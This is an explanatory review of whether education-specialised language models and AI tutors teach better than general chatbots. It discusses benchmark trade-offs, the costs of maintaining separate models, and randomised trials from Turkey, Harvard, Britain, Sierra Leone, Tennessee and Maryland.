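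Whether a specialised model's loss of other skills matters depends on how it is used. sii-research's *InnoSpark3.0 35B 260709* reports that a newer InnoSpark scored 96.6 on the education test EduBench, while Nex-N2-mini, a general-purpose model from the family InnoSpark was trained from, scored 89.2. On tasks that require operating a computer by typing commands, InnoSpark scored 33.7 and Nex-N2-mini scored 60.7. A programming teacher might notice this difference, though a history teacher would not.

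Specialisation can also weaken teaching itself. sii-research's *InnoSpark3.0 9B 260630* compares a smaller version with its base, Qwen3.5-9B. Most scores rose, including general ones, and the EduBench total went from 84.8 to 87.4. But the score for developing higher-order thinking fell from 74.2 to 69.4. A school that looked only at the total would miss a decline in something it probably values more than tone or relevance.

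Developers try to limit such losses by mixing general examples into the training data. General examples made up about 13 per cent of OmniEdu's training examples, and its largest version improved from 65.0 to 68.0 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a general test with images. Mixing does not always work, however. Septend's model also trained on general reasoning examples, but its performance still fell.

### Education training inside a general model

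Google has largely avoided choosing between a specialised and a general model by adding LearnLM's teaching abilities to Gemini 2.5. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with four versions of rival models in 1,333 match-ups. As in LearnLM's evaluation, educators played students in conversations with two unnamed models, and other experts read the conversations and chose the better tutor.

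Excluding ties, these readers preferred Gemini 73.2 per cent of the time. The figure ranged from 61 per cent against ChatGPT-4o, the version then used in the ChatGPT app, to 82 per cent against an older GPT-4o. In a separate test, the models rewrote articles for a given school grade. Gemini missed the intended reading level by an average of 0.99 grades and ChatGPT-4o, the next best, by 1.74.

The educators who had played the students saw less difference and rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a poor tutor.

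Google ran the arena and chose the scenarios and rubric, so it may have trained its model for the same qualities that the arena measured. Because the arena didn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the education training, it also can't show how much of the lead came from that training and how much from a stronger model overall.

Jiang and colleagues say that on ELBench, InnoSpark fell behind general-purpose models that had no education-specific training. But the leader on basic education was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a successor to models that did have it. If Google kept the teaching data in later versions, the result partly supports education training. The same training might help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the newer GPT-5.5 on TutorMoments.

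### Is a separate model worth maintaining?

One argument for a separate model is that it can cost less to run. Septend's model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each word, and fine-tuning shortened its typical output by 55 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 72 per cent on a programming test. Shorter outputs make each reply faster and cheaper, and the savings add up across thousands of pupils. Running a model locally can still be expensive. The Shanghai Innovation Institute recommends four A100 processors for InnoSpark, and most schools have no such hardware.

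Privacy and control are stronger arguments. A school that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send pupils' conversations to a company. It also decides when the model changes, whereas a company can replace the model behind its service and change how the school's tested instructions work. Governments may want control as well. In August 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute presented InnoSpark as a Chinese education model free from outside control.

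Running an open model locally gives a school privacy and control whether or not the model is specialised. The school could use an ordinary Qwen model with a good system instruction. Specialisation is worthwhile only if it makes the local model teach noticeably better than that, and OmniEdu's results suggest that the gain could range from negligible to large, depending on the test.

The main argument against a separate model is that its base soon becomes outdated. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open model of the same size as InnoSpark-235B, ranked 21st of 128 models on general capability when it came out in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)*. It now ranks 131st of 241. Liang and colleagues' tests show the effect on education models. Five older ones, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all scored lower on TutorBench than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with no education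 training. Their scores were reduced because they couldn't process the images in some questions, but they also scored lower on teaching in LongTutor.

To keep up with newer general models, developers have to repeat the training, as InnoSpark's developers did when they released versions on newer bases in the summer of 2026. This is easier if they don't tie the training examples and tests to a particular model. For example, developers could also use OmniEdu's 69,999 public examples to fine-tune next year's Qwen. They would still need to check each new version with teachers, because the same examples can improve one model and make another worse, as Yuan and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama.

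## Do students learn more from an adapted model?

Only students' results can show whether they learn more from a tutor that gets better ratings. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers divide students, classes or schools into groups by chance and give each group something different. The groups should then be alike on average in ability and motivation, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from what they were given.

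A trial can measure the effect of adaptation only if it compares an adapted chatbot with a plain one, and most trials of AI tutors leave the plain one out. Suppose students who practise without AI average 60 on a later test, students with a plain chatbot average 54, and students with an adapted chatbot average 61. Adaptation raises the average by 7 points, but a school with no chatbot would gain only 1 point by introducing the adapted one. A trial without the plain chatbot would show the 1-point gain, but researchers could not tell whether adaptation had contributed anything.

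### Plain GPT-4, guided GPT-4 and no AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) included all three groups. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. According to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), the teacher explained a topic in each session, and the students practised with whatever help their group had. They then took an exam on very similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

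One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT, with a simple instruction to act as a mathematics tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, designed with teachers' help, to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. The instructions also included the correct solution to each problem.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
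|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the average of the group without AI. If that group averaged 30 marks out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group averaged about 25. The effect of adaptation is the difference between the two chatbot groups. If "about the same" means exactly equal, the GPT Tutor group scored about 20 per cent higher on the exam than the GPT Base group. Adaptation therefore prevented a loss but produced no exam gain over books and notes, even though the GPT Tutor group's practice scores were more than double those of the group without AI.

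The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they taught. Dolan reports that most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. Some of these students were copying wrong solutions, while GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct ones. The trial can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of correct mathematics. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students who copied from one today would at least see correct working. But they would also have less reason to do the problem themselves, so it is hard to predict whether the loss would be smaller or larger.

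Asking the students would not have revealed the problem. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

### Holding back the answer doesn't always help

Several later trials also compared two versions of a chatbot, or two ways of giving students access to one. The table lists five that Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a 2026 review from Stanford University.

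| Students | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 122 at high schools in Belgium and Spain | Step-by-step reasoning, or the solution alone | Better performance with the reasoning |
| 199 at American colleges | GPT-5 feedback with the answer and an explanation at once, or with encouragement and hints first | Higher test scores with the answer at once |
| 241 in German grades 7 to 9 | GPT-4o with added prompts about motivation or learning strategies, or without them | No significant difference in knowledge |
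| 105 at university in Spain | Chatbot access that software switched on and off, or constant access | Higher reading scores with controlled access, but no clear gain over having no chatbot |
| 334 at university in Germany | Chatbot access after a ten-minute delay, or from the start | Better results with access from the start |

The American result seems to contradict the Turkish one, because the students who got answers immediately learned more. Timing may explain this. The American students appear to have submitted an attempt before getting any feedback, so they had already thought about the problem when they read the explanation, whereas the Turkish students could ask GPT Base for a solution before trying anything. Students who had to work through hints first reported more mental effort and independence, and they resubmitted their work more often, but they still scored lower.

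Walker and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the substance of the guidance matters more than whether a tool is educational. GPT Tutor used guidance from teachers who knew the problems, whereas the American chatbot wrote its own hints and the German one added study advice without changing the content. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in age group, subject, length and model, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

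A plain chatbot does not always harm learning either. In another trial in the review, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with ordinary generative AI or with traditional resources. Those who used AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later, when they had no help. The Americans were trying to understand a topic, while the Turkish students had problems to finish and so had a stronger reason to ask for answers.

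### Adapted tutors against ordinary teaching

Trials that compare an adapted tutor with other teaching show schools whether the tutor is worth using. The largest gains come from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had each of 194 undergraduates take one lesson in class and one with an AI tutor over two consecutive weeks. The class was a strong comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on and discuss problems instead of only listening.

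Students still did better with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations according to Machine Herald (2026), and 70 per cent finished the lesson in less than the hour the class took. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student would score higher than 77 to 90 per cent of students taught in the class.

Effects that large rarely persist in everyday use, and two features of the trial favoured the tutor. Each lesson covered a single topic and had its own test, so the trial didn't show what students would retain over a term. The researchers also scheduled the AI sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to the American broadcaster KQED, which doubted that even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. Kestin told KQED that the tutor seemed to help with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones. The tutor also let students work at their own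 pace, which isn't possible in a class, so part of the gain may be unrelated to how it replied.

Google first tested LearnLM with adults playing students. A later seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* explains that when students answered a mathematics question wrongly on the learning platform Eedi, they got a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM wrote the messages and a human tutor checked each one before it was sent. The researchers then tested whether students could correct the original answer, solve a new question on the same topic, and answer the first question of the next unit.

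Students who received the pre-written hints gave the fewest correct answers. Students tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors, and did better when they moved on to a new topic. The result on new topics is the most interesting, because a tutor can't produce it by revealing the answer to the current question.

Tutors checked LearnLM's messages, which makes it harder to credit the model alone for the results. They found factual errors in only 0.14 per cent of the messages and removed them before any student could be misled. No More Marking calculates that, without this checking, a student who exchanged 50 messages with LearnLM in every mathematics lesson would meet about 12 errors a year. A reader commenting on the article puts the share of messages that tutors changed for any reason at 23.6 per cent. If that is right, the students benefited from the tutors' judgement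 as well as from the model. The trial also had no group using ordinary Gemini, so it doesn't show whether LearnLM's special training helped.

Google's next trial, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), had no human checker. It tested Guided Learning, Gemini's teaching mode, in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used it for two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks. Teachers set the objectives and wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google locked the accounts to Guided Learning so that students could not switch to ordinary Gemini for quick answers.

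The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true benefit could be tiny or large. Stronger students benefited more, by an extra 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in starting score. If that relationship is a straight line, a student who started one standard deviation below average benefited by only about 0.06.

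Both groups of teachers had the same training, so the training can't explain the difference. But Gemini was introduced together with pair work, tablets and a structured lesson plan. Comparing it with ordinary Gemini in the same lessons would have been a much better test of the teaching mode. In a smaller trial of ChatGPT's study mode, Walker and colleagues report that 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders did better at argumentation and critical thinking with study mode than with peer feedback or no extra activity, but that trial also had no group using the ordinary version.

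### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied an adapted tutor for much longer. Over two years, randomly assigned students in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial math sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that its developers had set up to coach students instead of giving them answers.

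Students assigned to use it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That would put the average student ahead of about 53 per cent of the comparison group, instead of 50. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of up to 0.14 standard deviations.

The AI may have contributed little to even this modest gain, which was similar to what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI assistance. Usage records suggest that this is because students made limited use of the tutor. Although 96 per cent of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, so the tutor had little student reasoning to respond to.

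Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is the main obstacle. Their results are consistent with that but don't show that more use would have raised scores, because the students who wrote more may also have been more motivated.

Another trial in Walker and colleagues' review isolated the tutor's effect from that of practice. It gave 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8 the same mathematics exercises, with or without an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. It helped with one of the practised items, but only for students who had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. That rule probably made skipping the explanation less attractive.

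### The Maryland trial

The most negative result comes from the University of Maryland. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university wanted to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and that its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it first. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes the trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from science to the humanities.

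The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose who in each group would add the assistant. Fifteen instructors added it. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor had selected. It answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a tutor mode, which guided students towards the answer. Using it was optional for students.

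Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations and was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the assistant had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in up to one such trial in ten, which is weaker evidence than the usual limit of one in twenty. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for the others.

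Students with access also did less on the course website. Compared with students without access in other sections of the same course, they viewed fewer pages (by 0.37 standard deviations) and were active on fewer days (by 0.51). Their recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, assignment submissions and quizzes, was 0.90 lower. Fewer page views are expected if students ask the assistant when an essay is due instead of looking it up. Submitting less work is more worrying, because the assistant was never meant to replace that work.

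In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that the trial doesn't support its main claims. He points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those had just one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor mode on. He thinks that an assistant hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect, and that the large losses are therefore not believable as they stand.

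A simple calculation supports him. If the assistant harmed only the 15 per cent of students who used it, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.37. That would take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant. So if the effect is real, most of it must have come about another way.

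An official assistant may have made AI seem more acceptable, so students turned to ChatGPT or similar tools for their coursework. Instructors may also have changed how they taught or what they assigned. The results could also be due to chance. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and instructors decide both the grades and the number of quizzes. A few strict graders, or a few instructors who rarely assigned online activities, could shift the results if they happened to be in the same group. Statistical tests can account for this, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

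Liu and colleagues do not appear to have answered Bartanen publicly, but they had already conceded part of his case in their paper. He quotes their statement that the findings concern the assistant as configured in the study, not tutoring with more scaffolding. They also changed the paper's emphasis after the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The conference version has "access" in its title and adds the weaker result for all courses to its abstract. Neither the concession nor the new title explains how an assistant could lower the grades of people who didn't use it.

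The trial is poor evidence against adapted tutors because, although the assistant was grounded in the course, nearly all the instructors left it in a mode that simply answered questions. Students used it that way, with about 74 per cent of their requests seeking information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent concerning practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 per cent asking for feedback on their own work. The trial is better evidence that universities may achieve nothing, or do harm, if they switch on an assistant and leave students to find a use for it.

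### What the reviews can and can't settle

Walker and colleagues tried to collect all research on AI in education up to June 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Many of the others described how people use AI without testing its effects, so they were not necessarily bad studies. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons, and 32 met the standard for strong evidence. A language model did part of the screening and may have rejected some good papers.

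Forty-two of the 52 studies concern tools for students. They suggest that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. The group has become more cautious about the benefits of adaptation. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reported that tools with pedagogical guardrails showed more promise than general-purpose ones. The November review, which had more than twice as many studies, found that educational tools don't always outperform general-purpose chatbots and that it is unclear which features matter most.

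The economist David Deming (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The education of an AI skeptic*, using a partly different set of studies. He read 75, most of them randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. He also checked whether researchers might be hiding disappointing results. For 14 of the studies, the researchers had certainly published their plans in advance, which makes hiding results harder. Nine of those 14 were positive (64 per cent), almost the same share as in the full set (65 per cent).

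The check is reassuring but weak, because with only 14 studies the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 87 per cent. A count of positive results also combines studies of different questions. The Sierra Leone trial counts as a success for AI over ordinary lessons, but it doesn't show whether an adapted chatbot is better than a plain one.

Averaging the studies' results doesn't help much at present. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that combine other studies' results on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in them that reviewers had missed.

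### Why better tutoring may not raise scores

Low use is a long-standing problem with educational software. Barshay's article on the Maryland trial cites a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of students use such tools as directed. If a tutor raises those students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, the average for everyone given access rises by 0.015 standard deviations. An ordinary trial could not detect an effect that small, however good the tutor's replies were.

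How much students use a model depends heavily on what teachers do. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around Gemini, 69 per cent of students in the classes that had it reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. Google estimates that reaching this target produced a gain of 0.380 standard deviations. That estimate attributes almost all of the gain to the students who reached 12 hours, so it is too high if the other students also benefited.

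Barshay also describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that teachers in an Arizona school district could assign to their students. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week with it, though only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week. Students who used it more scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test. But this was not a randomised trial, and the difference may be because keener students practised more. Getting students to take part may also not be enough to improve their results. According to *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, evaluations suggest that adding human oversight to AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement.

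In the trial with 6,997 students, time with the tutor also replaced practice, and students may learn less from a good explanation than from the three problems they would otherwise have solved. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to say that they asked their instructors fewer questions. That could save time when the questions are about deadlines, but students could miss useful discussion when they are about ideas.

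Displacement is not inevitable, however. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied the 334 German students in the table above, who were preparing for an exam with money or another reward at stake. Students with an AI tutor did better than those with only a textbook and put no less effort into reading. But the session lasted only 25 minutes, and a student who is about to take an exam is less tempted to avoid the work than one with a whole term ahead.

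The test may also fail to match what the tutor taught. If a tutor in the Turkish trial had raised marks by 20 percentage points on the 15 per cent of the curriculum that the sessions covered, marks on an exam covering the whole term would have risen by only 3 points. In one of the American studies in Walker and colleagues' review, sixth-graders who used an AI reading and writing tool scored higher than others on their state's test but not on a second standardised test, so whether the tool appeared to help depended on the test used.

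A test can also match the teaching too closely. When exam questions are nearly identical to practice questions, students may do well by remembering a procedure they don't understand. In the Sierra Leone assessments, half the questions covered material taught during the trial and half covered broader or earlier mathematics, which is a reasonable compromise. Even a balanced test can miss what a tutor was adapted to do. For example, if an exam gives marks only for final answers, students will earn few extra marks from working with a tutor that pushes for rigour.

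### Did anyone measure the tutor's consistency?

None of these trials reports as a main result how consistent the tutor's teaching was, or tests whether more consistent teaching produced more learning. They measured averages, and even GPT Base's accuracy and LearnLM's error rate don't show how much the replies varied in teaching value between students or from one turn to the next.

The Sierra Leone trial came closest to measuring the teaching itself. Another Gemini model classified the tutor's messages and found that 76.4 per cent asked scaffolding questions and 2.1 per cent gave direct solutions. These shares measure how often the tutor made each move, but not whether it was appropriate at that point. Pairs of students shared devices with other pairs, so the researchers couldn't link the conversations to individual test results. Google and Fab AI say they intend to do so in later trials.

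Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could take students' messages from a trial's records, send each one to the tutor ten times and have teachers rate the replies. That would show how much the quality of replies to the same message varies by chance, and whether it varies more for some students than for others. To find out whether consistency itself affects learning, they would need to randomly assign each student to one of two tutors, whose replies get the same average rating but vary more in quality for one tutor than the other, and then test the students without help some weeks later.
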